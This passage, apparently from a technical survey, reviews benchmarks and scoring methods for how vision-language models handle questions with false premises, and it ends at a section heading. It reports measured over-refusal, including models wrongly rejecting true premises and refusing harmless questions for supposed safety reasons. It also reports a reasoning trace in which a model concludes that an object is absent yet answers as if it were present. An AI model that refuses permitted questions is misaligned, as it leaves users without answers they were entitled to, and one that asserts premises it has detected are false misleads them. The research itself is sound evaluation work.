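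- **Reasoning:** logical relations and common sense

A vision-language model finds a premise of the required type in a photograph and writes a short caption that includes it. A language model then replaces the premise with a false one and writes a question that states the false premise but asks about something else in the caption. The process is fully automatic, which makes it cheap, but none of its three stages checks the replacement against the photograph. If the language model changes "dog" to "cat" and the photograph also has a cat in the background, the supposedly false premise is true.

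### Open questions and multiple choice

All of these sets let the model answer in its own words, so a person or a program has to judge whether each answer corrects the premise. Multiple-choice questions avoid the need for that judgment. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built HumbleBench, which has 22,831 multiple-choice questions about objects, relations and attributes. Each question has five options, and the last is "None of the above".

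Its construction shows how much checking automatically generated questions can need. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 41,843 candidates from labelled objects, relations, captions and short descriptions of attributes. Four members of the research team then compared every candidate with its picture. They deleted 45% and corrected another 11%, so fewer than half were kept unchanged. The deletion rate was 41% for object questions, 44% for attribute questions and 50% for relation questions. These rates may not apply to JBA, whose questions come from newer models and a different procedure, but they are a good reason to check a sample of JBA's questions by hand.

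The format's equivalent of wrongful rejection is the false-NOTA rate, the share of questions with a correct option on which the model chooses "None of the above". This rate can be misleading, because a model may simply prefer a certain position in the list. Ovis2-8B had a false-NOTA rate of 12.8% when "None of the above" always came last. The rate fell to 2.3% when Tong and colleagues shuffled the options, so most of the model's apparent caution was a preference for the last option.

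Multiple choice can't replace open questions, however. Like an existence question, it gives the model a way to object, which a user who asks "What brand is the car?" does not. Even with this help, the strongest models chose "None of the above" on only about half of the questions where it was correct. That answer is also ambiguous. If the other options are four car brands, a model might choose it because there is no car or because it thinks the car is some other brand.

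The mix of questions also affects overall accuracy. "None of the above" is correct for only 14.57% of HumbleBench questions, so a model could reach about 85% accuracy without ever choosing it. Researchers therefore have to report separate scores for questions where "None of the above" is correct and questions where it isn't.

### Adding matching true-premise questions

A good true-premise question differs from its false-premise partner only in whether the premise is true. For the photograph of the bus, "What colour is the bus?" is a suitable partner for "What colour is the car?" An existence question is unsuitable because it calls for a yes or no instead of a colour. The answer must also be visible in the picture. If the bus has no visible badge, "What brand is the bus?" is a bad test of wrongful rejection, since "I can't tell" would be a reasonable answer.

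CP-Bench was designed for this comparison. Its development and test halves each have 500 false-premise and 500 true-premise questions. The absent objects usually appear in similar scenes, such as a railway in a picture related to trains. Khayatan and colleagues, who later used the benchmark, give its size as 750 questions of each kind, so results from different papers may not come from the same set. JBA makes its true-premise questions by skipping the replacement step, so the language model writes them from the same kind of caption but keeps the correct premise.

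The main sets compare as follows, including FPCO-Dialog and KoNA, which test wrong descriptions of things that are in the picture:

| Set | False-premise questions | Questions about what is there | Same form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOPE | About 29,500 questions about absent objects | Questions from nine other datasets | No |
| HaloQuest | 3,002, of which 304 are for evaluation | Hard questions about visible details | No |
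| CP-Bench | 500 in each half | 500 in each half | Yes |
| JBA | Thirteen types of premise | Questions from the same process with the premise unchanged | Yes |
| HalluScope | One per image, about 3,000 images in each subset | Existence questions | No |
| PVFH-Bench | Two per image, 258 images | Existence questions | No |
| Guo and colleagues' hand-checked pairs | 235, about edited pictures | The same questions about the original pictures | Yes, word for word |
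| HumbleBench | None as such, but no listed answer is right in 14.57% of questions | Questions with one right answer listed | Yes, but multiple choice |
| FPCO-Dialog | Seven per conversation, 1,080 conversations | Three per conversation | Yes, but always asked first |
| KoNA | A compound question with a false detail | The same question with the detail corrected | Yes |

HalluScope and PVFH-Bench are good tools for studying why models accept false premises, but they can't show whether a model wrongly rejects true ones. Each picture in PVFH-Bench has two existence questions, one about the visible object and one about its lookalike, and two false-premise questions, one about the lookalike and one about the ordinary absent object. HalluScope has three existence questions and one false-premise question. Because neither benchmark includes true-premise questions, a model could get full marks on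 both by answering the existence questions correctly and replying "There is no such thing in the picture" to everything else. It would then give the same reply when asked the colour of a bus that is in the picture.

Both sets would be easy to extend, because each already names a present object for every picture. HalluScope could include a question about what is written on the bat, if the picture shows any writing, and PVFH-Bench could include one about whether the newspaper is in the upper or lower half of the picture. Most of the extra work would be checking the present objects, because their labels were less reliable in the PVFH-Bench audit.

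## Scoring answers to false-premise and true-premise questions

Keyword matching is a poor way to score free-form answers. A program that searches for "no car" would miss "The only vehicle I can see is a bus", and one that searches for "not" would accept "The car is not a Toyota". Reading every answer by hand is slow, since the test half of CP-Bench alone produces 1,000 answers per model. Most researchers therefore use a judge model, a language model that labels each answer using written rules.

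### What the judge is told

For PVFH-Bench, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-Flash as the judge. It receives the question and the answer without the picture, which it doesn't need because the benchmark already records that the object is missing. An answer to a false-premise question fails if it is a bare yes or no, or if it gives a location or comparison as though the object were there. It passes if it says that the object is missing, rejects the premise in some other way, or declines to choose a location because the object isn't there.

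Other benchmarks use other rules, which changes what a score means. Khayatan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge answers to CP-Bench, with rules that treat a refusal such as "I'm unable to tell" the same as a denial that the object is there. A bare refusal therefore counts as a correction when the premise is false and as a wrongful rejection when it is true, although it doesn't say whether the object is there.

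They gave the same judge a different prompt for their own benchmark, HalluScope. This prompt supplies the answer and the object's name but not the question, and the judge must mark the object as absent if the answer doesn't mention it. If a question asks about the logo on a baseball cap and the model answers "It says Nike", this rule, taken literally, would count the answer as saying there is no cap. LLaVA-1.5-7B can't have gained much from this, since it scored only about 6%, but a model that gives shorter answers might.

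### How often the judge is wrong

Wang and colleagues tested their judge on 200 answers, 50 from each of the benchmark's four question types. A person labelled each answer without seeing the judge's label, and the two agreed on 191 (95.5%). Half of the answers were to existence questions, where the judge only had to recognise a yes or a no. Agreement was lowest, at 46 out of 50 (92%), on questions that presupposed a lookalike object, which are the benchmark's main focus. With so few answers, the true rate for those questions could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%.

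This is good enough to compare correction rates that differ by tens of percentage points. It is much weaker support for measuring wrongful rejections, because the check included no open questions with true premises, which PVFH-Bench lacks. Small judging errors also matter more for wrongful rejections. If a judge mislabels 4% of answers in each direction, a model that corrects 60% of false premises would appear to correct about 59%, but one that rejects 1% of true premises would appear to reject about 5%. Anyone measuring wrongful rejection should therefore read the answers that the judge labelled as rejections, which are usually few, and a sample of the others.

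The choice of judge can also change the ranking of models. Wang and colleagues had used Qwen models both to build the benchmark and to grade the answers, so they had GPT-5.4-mini regrade all ten models. Qwen3.5-Plus stayed in first place and lost only 0.78 points overall, which suggests the original judge had not favoured it much. Seed-2.0-Lite lost 4.55 points overall. On questions that presupposed a lookalike, its score fell from 68.60% to 54.26%, which moved it from second place to fourth.

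The reason was that Seed-2.0-Lite often denied that the object was present and then gave a location anyway, either for a visible substitute or, hypothetically, for the missing object. These two kinds of answer deserve different scores. "There is no magazine, but the newspaper is in the lower half" corrects the premise and helps the user, and is usually the best reply. "There is no magazine, but it would be in the lower half" correctly denies that the magazine is there but invents a location for it.

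GPT-5.4-mini was stricter on mixed answers than the first judge, although both used the same criteria. Those criteria fail an answer that gives a location only if it doesn't also deny the premise, so a literal reading would pass both examples. A separate label for mixed answers would remove the need to mark them as pass or fail, and readers could then see how much of a model's score depends on these answers.

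### Calculating the wrongful rejection rate

The judge's labels give the correction rate, C, and the wrongful rejection rate, W. They also give three other measures:

- Precision, P, is the share of the model's rejections that were justified because the premise really was false.
- Recall, R, is the share of false premises that the model caught, so it is the same as C.
- F1 combines precision and recall, as it does for POPE: 2PR / (P + R).

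All three treat a correction as the "positive" result, as Wu and colleagues do for CP-Bench. They report precision and recall but not W, which readers can work out for themselves. If a test has n questions of each type, the model makes C × n justified rejections and W × n unjustified ones. The n cancels out, so:

P = C / (C + W)

Solving for W, and writing R in place of C, gives:

W = R(1 − P) / P

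If the two types of question are not equally common, the result has to be multiplied by the ratio of false-premise to true-premise questions.

In the published results for the test half of CP-Bench, GPT-4o has a precision of 82.5% and a recall of 88.8%, so its W is 0.888 × 0.175 / 0.825, or about 19%. It corrected 444 of the 500 false premises and rejected about 94 of the 500 true ones. It accepted the other 406 true premises, so its accuracy is (444 + 406) / 1,000, or 85.0%, which matches the published figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a precision of 82.4% and a recall of 90.0%, also has a W of about 19%.

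These are historical results for models from 2024, and they say nothing about current ones. The table adds three other models that Wu and colleagues accessed through an online service:

| Model | Precision | Recall (C) | Derived W | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 90.0% | 19% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 88.8% | 19% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.6% | 83.3% | 31% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4V | 86.6% | 61.0% | 9% | 71.6% |
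| InternVL-2-Pro | 81.5% | 53.0% | 12% | 64.2% |

The table leaves out GLM-4V because its published figures are inconsistent. Its recall and F1 are both listed as 79.7%, but its precision is 82.1%, and F1 can equal recall only if precision equals recall. A recall of about 77.4% would match the published F1 and accuracy, so the printed recall is probably a copying error. If so, GLM-4V's W would be about 17%.

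A rate of 19% is surprisingly high, given that Ma and colleagues found that models wrongly disputed only about 1% of true descriptions in FPCO-Dialog. Some of the difference probably comes from the questions, which Wu and colleagues based on objects that a detection model had found and then selected by hand for difficulty. If the detector was wrong, or the picture didn't show the detail in question, a sensible answer could count as a wrongful rejection. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, though it didn't rank first.

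The rate also depends on the pictures. On the development half of CP-Bench, which uses generated images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was 94.3%. With that F1, W could be at most about 12%, even if the model corrected every false premise. The 19% on the test half is therefore a result for one set of questions, not a measure of the model's general tendency to deny what an image shows.

### Why F1 alone misleads

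With equal numbers of both question types, F1 can be written in terms of the two rates:

F1 = 2C / (1 + C + W)

A model that rejects every premise has a C and a W of 100%, so its F1 is 2/3, or about 67%. That is higher than the 64.2% of InternVL-2-Pro, which most users would prefer because it corrected about half of the false premises and wrongly rejected only 12% of the true ones.

F1 also ranks GPT-4o mini six points above GPT-4V. GPT-4o mini corrected more false premises (83% against 61%), but it wrongly rejected 31% of true ones, compared with 9% for GPT-4V. Their accuracies are almost the same, at 75.9% and 75.8%. Which model is better depends on how often users' premises are false and how much harm each kind of error does, and neither score accounts for these.

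Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of questions. CP-Bench has equal numbers of false and true premises, but users probably ask far more questions with true premises. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 questions had a false premise, and GPT-4o kept its CP-Bench rates. It would correct about 44 false premises and wrongly reject about 179 true ones, so its precision would fall from 82.5% to about 20%. Its real precision would probably be higher, because ordinary questions are easier than hand-picked ones. Still, when false premises are rare, a modest W can produce more errors than a high C prevents.

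### Two versions of F1 on the same benchmark

Wu and colleagues report an F1 of 5.7% on CP-Bench for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. Khayatan and colleagues report 66.79% for the same model, although they found that it corrected only 0.54% of false premises (about four questions). It accepted every true premise.

If corrections are the positive result, these rates give an F1 of 2 × 0.0054 / (1 + 0.0054 + 0), or about 1.1%. The published figure appears only if accepting a true premise is the positive result. For every 100 questions of each type, the model then has 100 correct positives, the true premises it accepted, and 99.46 incorrect ones, the false premises it also accepted:

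- Precision is 100 / (100 + 99.46) = 0.50135.
- Recall is 100 / 100 = 1, because the model accepted every true premise.
- F1 is 2 × 0.50135 × 1 / (0.50135 + 1) = 0.6679, or 66.79%.

Most of the gap between the two papers therefore comes from what each counts as positive. The remaining difference, between 5.7% and 1.1%, arises because the model corrected 3.0% of false premises in Wu and colleagues' test but only 0.54% in the later one. The two tests used different judges and perhaps different sets of questions.

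Under the second convention, a program that never questions a premise scores 66.67%, for the same reason that an "always yes" program scores about 67% on POPE. This can make the scores misleading. Khayatan and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B corrected 19.19% of false premises and accepted 87.97% of true ones, and they report an F1 of 65.46%, below LLaVA's. Counting corrections as the positive result would reverse the order of the two models, with an F1 of about 29% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 1.1% for LLaVA.

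Researchers should report C and W separately, along with the number of questions behind each. Readers can calculate precision, accuracy and either version of F1 from those figures, but they can't recover C and W from F1 alone. If a single number is unavoidable, C − W is safer, because it is zero for any model that treats true and false premises alike. However, C − W is about 52 percentage points for both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4V, so, like accuracy, it doesn't show how they differ.

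### Separating denials, hedges and refusals

Even a separate W can mix up several kinds of over-caution, because a judge may count a bare refusal as a denial.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, used a more detailed set of labels to study why models refuse. Their test has 900 questions that the accompanying pictures can't answer, of which 188 have false premises. A judge model, Qwen3.5, puts each response into one of four categories:

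- **Attempted answer:** the model commits to an answer, even a hedged one.
- **Evidence-based refusal:** it declines because the picture doesn't settle the question, the premise is unsupported or the wording is ambiguous.
- **Safety-based refusal:** it declines because it describes the request as harmful or otherwise not allowed.
- **Generic refusal:** it declines without giving a clear reason of either kind.

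The judge also flags any response that combines refusal language with a real attempt to answer, whatever its main category. These mixed responses made up about 2% of the three original models' responses, but as much as 33% after some kinds of training.

Between 29% and 38% of the original models' refusals were generic, so counting every refusal would have credited the models with detecting problems they never mentioned. None of these refusals was safety-based, but when Suresh and colleagues added an instruction after the question to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 22 safety-based refusals, although all the questions were harmless.

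These categories were designed for unanswerable questions, and they need some changes before they can measure over-caution on answerable ones. The table applies them to possible answers to "What colour is the bus?", for a clear photograph of a red bus, and compares them with the rules that Khayatan and colleagues used for CP-Bench:

| Answer | Suresh and colleagues' category | Khayatan and colleagues' label |
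|---|---|---|
| "It is red." | Attempted answer | Premise accepted |
| "The bus looks red, though it might be orange." | Attempted answer | Premise accepted |
| "There is no bus in the picture." | Evidence-based refusal | Premise rejected |
| "The picture is too dark to tell." | Evidence-based refusal | Premise rejected |
| "I can't discuss vehicles for safety reasons." | Safety-based refusal | Premise rejected |
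| "I can't help with that." | Generic refusal | Premise rejected |
| "I can't tell, but the bus is probably red." | Attempted answer, flagged as mixed | Unclear |

Neither scheme distinguishes the needless hedge from the plain answer. The four-category scheme also groups the denial that the bus is there with the complaint about the light, and the two-way label groups both with every other refusal. A test for over-caution should therefore label denials, refusals and hedges separately, and count only denials in W. It can then report the rates of refusal and hedging on true-premise questions alongside W.

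Comparing a model's answers question by question under two conditions can show changes that don't appear in the totals. When Suresh and colleagues put the safety instruction before the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but the model started refusing 6.3% of the questions and stopped refusing another 7.9%.

*Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025) applies this kind of comparison to training. It describes a way to teach models to decline questions that a video can't answer, and it uses an "excessive refusal score" to track refusals of questions that the model could answer correctly before training. The score rose after training, which the paper names as a key limitation of its method.

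The same idea works for true-premise questions about images. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 such questions correctly before training. Afterwards it refuses 40 of those 400, along with 30 of the 100 it used to get wrong. Its overall refusal rate is 14%, but only the 40 refusals, or 10% of the 400, replaced correct answers. Some of the other 30 may be improvements, because the model now says it can't tell instead of giving a wrong answer. This measure misses any over-caution that was there before training, because a model that already denied the bus was there had no correct answer to lose.

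A simpler check is to ask the model to describe the picture and count how often it refuses. In Suresh and colleagues' study, none of the trained models refused any of 176 such requests, even though some refused about 95% of the unanswerable questions. This shows that the models don't refuse everything, but it doesn't test whether they wrongly reject premises, because "Explain what is in the image" doesn't presuppose any particular object. Wrongful rejection can only show up on questions that the pictures can answer, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their test has no matched questions of that kind.

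## Finding out why a model accepts a false premise

A model may name the brand of a car that isn't in the image for several reasons. It may be bad at recognising cars, it may expect one because streets usually have them, or it may have mistaken another object for a car. It may also have detected that there was no car and answered anyway because the question implied there was one. The cause matters because teaching a model to challenge premises would do little to help one that can't recognise cars.

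Researchers separate the causes by asking several questions about the same picture. For the photograph of the bus, they could use these:

| Question | Right response | Likely cause of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a bus in the image?" | Yes | Failure to see the bus |
| "Is there a piano in the image?" | No | A general tendency to say "yes" |
| "Is there a car in the image?" | No | Expectation, because streets usually have cars |
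| "Is there a tram in the image?" | No | Confusion with the bus |
| "What brand is the car?" | There is no car | The question's wording, added to expectation |
| "Is the tram on the left or the right?" | There is no tram, only a bus | The question's wording, added to confusion |

Comparing two of these questions isolates a cause only if they differ in nothing else, and the existing benchmarks don't always manage that.

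### Expectation and wording

HalluScope tests expectation and wording. These are the scores that Khayatan and colleagues report for five models before any training on false premises, using objects from MSCOCO's human labels:

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise about the plausible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
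| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

All five models recognised more than 92% of the objects present, so failing to see them explains few of the errors. The results were similar for objects that a detection model had found, except that Molmo correctly denied only 76.5% of the random objects, although the paper describes all such scores as above 85%. A general tendency to say "yes" probably explains some of Molmo's other errors too.

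The questions about random and plausible objects have the same wording and the same right answer, "no", but LLaVA scored 36.5 percentage points lower on the plausible ones, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 15.7 points lower. Khayatan and colleagues attribute such drops to what models have learned about which objects appear together. That is the most likely explanation, but part of the drops may have other causes. A plausible object is more likely than a random one to resemble something in the picture, as a baseball cap resembles a batting helmet, and more likely to have been wrongly labelled as absent.

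The last two columns concern the same object in the same picture, and the scores fall again, by 48.3 points for LLaVA and 16.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But the two questions also differ in format. The existence question ends with an instruction to answer only yes or no, while the false-premise question is open. A model that guessed at random would get half of the existence questions right and almost none of the open ones, so its score would drop sharply even if presuppositions had no effect on it. However, the rule that credits answers for not mentioning the object may make the drop look smaller.

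LLaVA's yes-or-no answers still depended on the picture to some extent, since it said "yes" to 94.8% of the present objects and 45.4% of the plausible absent ones. It said "no" to the other 54.6% of the absent objects but rejected only 6.3% of the premises that took those same objects for granted. So on at least 48.3% of the pictures, it accepted a premise about an object that it denied when asked directly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the minimum is 16.7% of the pictures, or nearly half of its failures on false premises.

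Saying that an object is absent and rejecting a question that presupposes it also seem to be partly separate skills. Qwen2-VL-7B did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on direct questions about plausible objects but worse on questions that presupposed them. Qwen2-VL-7B was used in the labelling, which may explain why it did better on the direct questions but not why it did worse on the others.

HalluScope has no questions that presuppose a random object, such as "What is the statue made of?" for the baseball game. It therefore can't show whether the wording alone would mislead a model when nothing else makes the object plausible.

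### Objects that resemble something in the picture

PVFH-Bench comes closer to testing that, because some of its questions presuppose an ordinary absent object instead of a lookalike. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, first without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows six of them and the average for all ten:

| Model | Present object, asked directly | Lookalike, asked directly | Ordinary absent object, presupposed | Lookalike, presupposed |
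|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.8% | 79.8% | 93.8% | 74.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97.3% | 82.6% | 83.0% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.7% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 58.1% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 93.8% | 82.2% | 86.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.8% | 67.1% | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 96.5% | 62.8% | 19.4% | 1.9% |
| Average of all ten | 97.4% | 77.8% | 72.8% | 43.5% |

Models that recognize present objects about equally well can fail on false premises for different reasons. Gemma-3-4B rejected only 19.4% of the premises about ordinary absent objects, so a leading question was usually enough to mislead it. Qwen3.5-Plus rejected 93.8% of them. Its score on lookalikes was only five points lower when the question presupposed them than when it asked about them directly, so most of its errors probably come from visual confusion. Its results may overstate its ability, because it chose the lookalikes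 itself and had already judged them to be absent. LLaMA-4-Scout handled a leading question or a lookalike fairly well on its own, but failed almost half the time when a leading question presupposed a lookalike.

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because they use the same pictures and question templates and differ only in the missing object. Replacing an ordinary object with a lookalike lowered average accuracy by 29.3 points. The drop was 28.0 points when GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers, so the judge's strictness can't explain the effect.

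The two difficulties also seem to reinforce each other. PVFH-Bench never asks directly whether an ordinary absent object is present, but if models always answered such questions correctly, a lookalike would lower average accuracy by 22.2 points and a presupposition by 27.2. If these effects added up, accuracy with both would be about 51%, but it is actually 43.5%. If models answered some of the direct questions wrong, the separate effects would be smaller and the gap between expected and actual accuracy would be larger.

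Some of the failures could be harmless, because a user who asks about "the magazine" may mean the newspaper. This is possible in only three of the eight templates. The other five also name the visible object, as in "Is the magazine to the left or to the right of the newspaper?", so the user can't be calling the newspaper a magazine. Scoring the three templates separately would show how much of the problem is harmless.

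Wang and colleagues also looked at the errors models made on questions that presupposed a lookalike. With reasoning on, the model had rejected the same lookalike when asked directly in more than two thirds of these errors. This result follows almost entirely from the overall scores, so it adds little evidence. With reasoning on, models rejected 81.2% of the lookalikes when asked directly and 40.2% when the question presupposed them. The difference, 41.1% of all cases, is the smallest possible share in which a model rejected the lookalike only when asked directly, and it already makes up 69% of the errors.

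The researchers had a language model read the reasoning in those cases and label what went wrong. The most common failure was treating the visible object as evidence for the missing one, for example by using the newspaper's position as the magazine's. Simply assuming that the missing object existed was less common. These labels deserve some caution because the human check covered the grading of answers but not the labelling. Most of the templates also require a comparison with the visible object, so the reasoning would mention that object whatever the cause of the error.

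Neither HalluScope nor PVFH-Bench tested a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in these comparisons. The causes vary so much among the models they did test that the results are a poor guide to those companies' newest systems.

### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning gives a model room to check whether an object is there before it answers. In PVFH-Bench it made matters worse. The table compares five models with and without reasoning, and shows Qwen3.5-Plus separately because its scores changed most:

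| Question | Five-model average without reasoning | Five-model average with reasoning | Qwen3.5-Plus without reasoning | Qwen3.5-Plus with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present object, asked directly | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Lookalike, asked directly | 79.3% | 81.2% | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary absent object, presupposed | 84.7% | 74.4% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| Lookalike, presupposed | 60.9% | 40.2% | 74.8% | 36.8% |

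Reasoning hardly changed the answers to direct questions, so it did not make the models worse at recognising objects. Almost all the harm was on questions with false premises. All five models did worse when the question presupposed a lookalike, and four did worse when it presupposed an ordinary absent object. The fifth, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 81.4% to 87.2% on the ordinary objects.

For the two Qwen3-VL models, Wang and colleagues compared separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions, which differ in training as well as in whether they reason. The other three comparisons switch reasoning on and off in the same model, so they are better evidence about reasoning itself. With the two Seed models, the researchers could also set the amount of reasoning, from minimal to high, and more reasoning did not steadily improve results. False-premise questions tended to produce longer reasoning, but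 that doesn't show that length causes the errors, because a model may write more when a question doesn't fit the picture.

One published example shows Qwen3.5-Plus getting the visual part right and still giving a wrong answer. The question was whether the licence plate was to the left or the right of the street sign, but the picture had no licence plate. The reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The model looked for something resembling a licence plate and concluded that there wasn't one.
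2. It considered that the user might be mistaken, or might mean an object that looked like a plate.
3. It repeated that it was confident there was no plate, then added, "But I have to answer the question."
4. It considered two possible substitutes. If the user meant the "For Rent" sign, the answer was "right", and if the user meant the "Chapman Court" sign, it was "left".
5. It replied that the licence plate was to the right of the street sign.

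The reasoning contained everything needed for a good reply, such as "There is no licence plate, but if you mean the 'For Rent' sign, it is on the right." The final answer left out both the fact that there was no plate and the guess about what the user meant. The remark about having to answer suggests that the two-way choice in the question contributed to the error.

The same model's reasoning about the missing magazine went wrong at an earlier step than in the licence-plate case. It described the folded paper as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then worked out where the paper was without going back to whether it was a magazine. The uncertainty here was about what the picture showed, while in the licence-plate case it was about what to say. Two selected examples can't show how common either pattern is, and a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it produced its answer.

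Kim and colleagues got better results on KoNA by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. On the single false-premise questions, which ask directly about a false detail, five of six models improved, including InternVL3-78B, which rose from 35% to 68%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 88% to 76%. On the compound questions, which presuppose the false detail, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 40% to 55% and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 38% to 49%. The three smaller or weaker models also improved, while GPT-5 stayed at 14%.

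The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. KoNA's false premises misstate a detail of something visible, such as the number of cats, so a model that starts by describing the picture may count the cats correctly and notice the error. In PVFH-Bench, the object is missing and the model must choose between two positions for it, so the model can use its reasoning to look for something that might pass for the object. Kim and colleagues also changed only the prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues switched on a mode that developers had trained for reasoning. The prompt did not help on every task, and it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on single unsafe requests from 60% to 34%.

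### Where the model's attention goes

Wang and colleagues call the PVFH-Bench failure "fixation", by which they mean that the model keeps returning to the lookalike's real counterpart. To test this, they measured attention, the set of weights that determines how much the model draws on each part of its input as it writes each piece of text. They located the visible object, such as the newspaper, and added up the attention to that region. They did this for 50 pictures, once with the direct question about the lookalike and once with the question that presupposed it:

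| Stage | Mean attention per piece of text, direct question | Mean attention per piece of text, presupposing question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.0104 | 0.0097 |
| Final answer | 0.0059 | 0.0069 |

During the final answer, attention to the visible object was about 17% higher when the question presupposed the lookalike. As the researchers say, this is consistent with fixation, but the evidence is weak. The median hardly changed (0.0024 against 0.0025), so a minority of high values must account for most of the increase. The standard deviations, 0.0090 and 0.0114, are also about ten times the difference between the means.

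Some questions also require more attention to the image than others. A model has to locate the newspaper to say whether a magazine is to the left of it, and also to reply correctly, "There is no magazine, only a newspaper." Comparing attention during correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of question would be more informative. If attention to the newspaper were equally high in both, it could not explain the errors. Even if it clearly differed, it might not have caused the wrong answers. Researchers could test this by reducing the attention and seeing whether the answers changed.

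The question's wording could also influence how the model represents the picture. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined what happens when a description of the task comes before the image. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal numbers. In the middle and late layers, the probes could predict from an object's representation whether the task referred to that object. Their accuracy stayed at chance when there was no text or when the text only described objects. A question can therefore change how a model represents the objects in an image, at least when the text comes first. The experiment concerned objects that were in the picture, so it doesn't show that a false premise makes a model represent an object that isn't there.

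### Whether the model registers the absence internally

Guo and colleagues used probes to test directly whether a model has information about an object's absence that its answer ignores. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-30B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers has 128 small sub-networks called experts, and a router gives each expert a probability for every piece of text before choosing eight to process it. The researchers recorded these 6,144 probabilities (48 × 128) for the word naming the object, such as "dog", before the model began to answer. Their probe turned them into a score between 0 and 1:

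score = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of rescaled probabilities, w and b are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe classifies the object as absent if the score is above a fixed threshold.

The probe, trained on 20,000 pairs of pictures, one with the object and one without, was right 98.5% of the time on 5,776 new pairs. A similar probe for Gemma-4-26B was right 96.7% of the time. The question is the same for both pictures in a pair, so the text alone can't reveal the answer. As expected, a probe that used only the word's initial representation, before the model had combined it with the picture, scored exactly 50%. A probe using just the third layer's probabilities reached 94.3%. Probes on the model's ordinary internal states did almost as well as probes on its routers.

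On 120 hand-checked pairs, the probe flagged 99.2% of the pictures with the object erased, but Qwen3-VL-30B answered questions about those pictures correctly only 37.2% of the time. So for most of the erased objects, the probe could detect the absence in the model's internal numbers even though the model's answer accepted the false premise. *TRAPSBench* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, makes a related claim in its subtitle, that models "encode but fail to express epistemic restraint". Outside researchers can't run probes like Guo and colleagues' on such closed models, because they can't see the internal numbers.

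The probe may not be detecting absence alone. Every picture without the object had been edited, so the probe could do well by picking up traces of the editing. It was much less reliable on OBER, a second collection of edited pictures. Given one picture with the object and one without, it gave the higher absence score to the one without about 81% of the time, compared with 99.9% on the first collection. At its original threshold, it also wrongly flagged the object as absent in 68.7% of the OBER pictures that contained it. A useful control would be to erase a different object and ask about one that remains. If the probe flagged the remaining object as absent, it would be responding to the editing.

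An accurate probe also can't show that the model uses the information. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of models that look for hazards on construction sites, makes this distinction and tests use separately by intervening in the model. Suresh and colleagues tried an intervention on refusal. They averaged a model's internal states over unanswerable questions that it had refused, subtracted the average over those it had answered, and added a scaled version of the difference while the model processed new questions:

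new state = old state + α × (refused average − answered average) / length of that difference

The constant α sets the strength of the push. Refusals increased by 1 to 15 percentage points in all 21 combinations of model and instruction. Random pushes of the same size had no reliable effect in the two conditions where the researchers tried them. These results show that changing the internal state can make a model more likely to refuse. As Suresh and colleagues point out, they don't show that this is how the unmodified model determines whether a question is answerable. False premises also made up only about a fifth of their test.

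Telling the models to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence had a larger effect, raising refusals by 19 to 45 points with the picture and question unchanged. Whether a model refuses therefore depends partly on its instructions, not only on how much it can see.

Guo and colleagues' instructions give the best evidence that Qwen3-VL-30B can often detect a missing object but fails to check for it. On the pictures with erased objects, telling the model to review the image carefully raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 39.0%. Telling it to verify that the named object was present, and to say so if it wasn't, raised accuracy to 83.2%. This result doesn't depend on the probe, and poor vision can't explain it, because the model and pictures were the same. A general instruction to correct false premises helped GPT-5 much less on KoNA's compound questions, raising its score from 14% to 18%. The models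 and premises differ, but the contrast suggests that a model benefits more from being told which premise to check than from being reminded that premises can be false.

The targeted instruction had a cost, however. When the object really was in the picture, it lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy from 96.3% to 89.3%.

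## Building the training data and training the model

Telling a model to check that the object named in a question is in the image helps, but few users would do this. Researchers therefore train models to reject false premises without the instruction. The training needs thousands of false-premise questions, each paired with a good answer. The main methods differ in where those answers come from.

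### Imitating ready-made corrections

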